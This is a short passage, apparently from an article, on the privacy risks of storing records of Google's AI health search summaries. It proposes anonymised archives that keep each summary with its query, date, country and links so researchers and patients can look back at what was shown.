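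The proposals to keep records raise privacy concerns. A stored history of health searches could leak or help an insurer discriminate, and DeVerna and colleagues want clear limits on who can see such data. Google could reduce the risk by archiving each summary with its query, date, country and links, but without the searcher's identity. Researchers could then study what Google had shown, and patients could look for a summary they had seen if they remembered roughly what they had searched for and when. Google would still need to edit or exclude some queries, because people include names and other private details in their searches.
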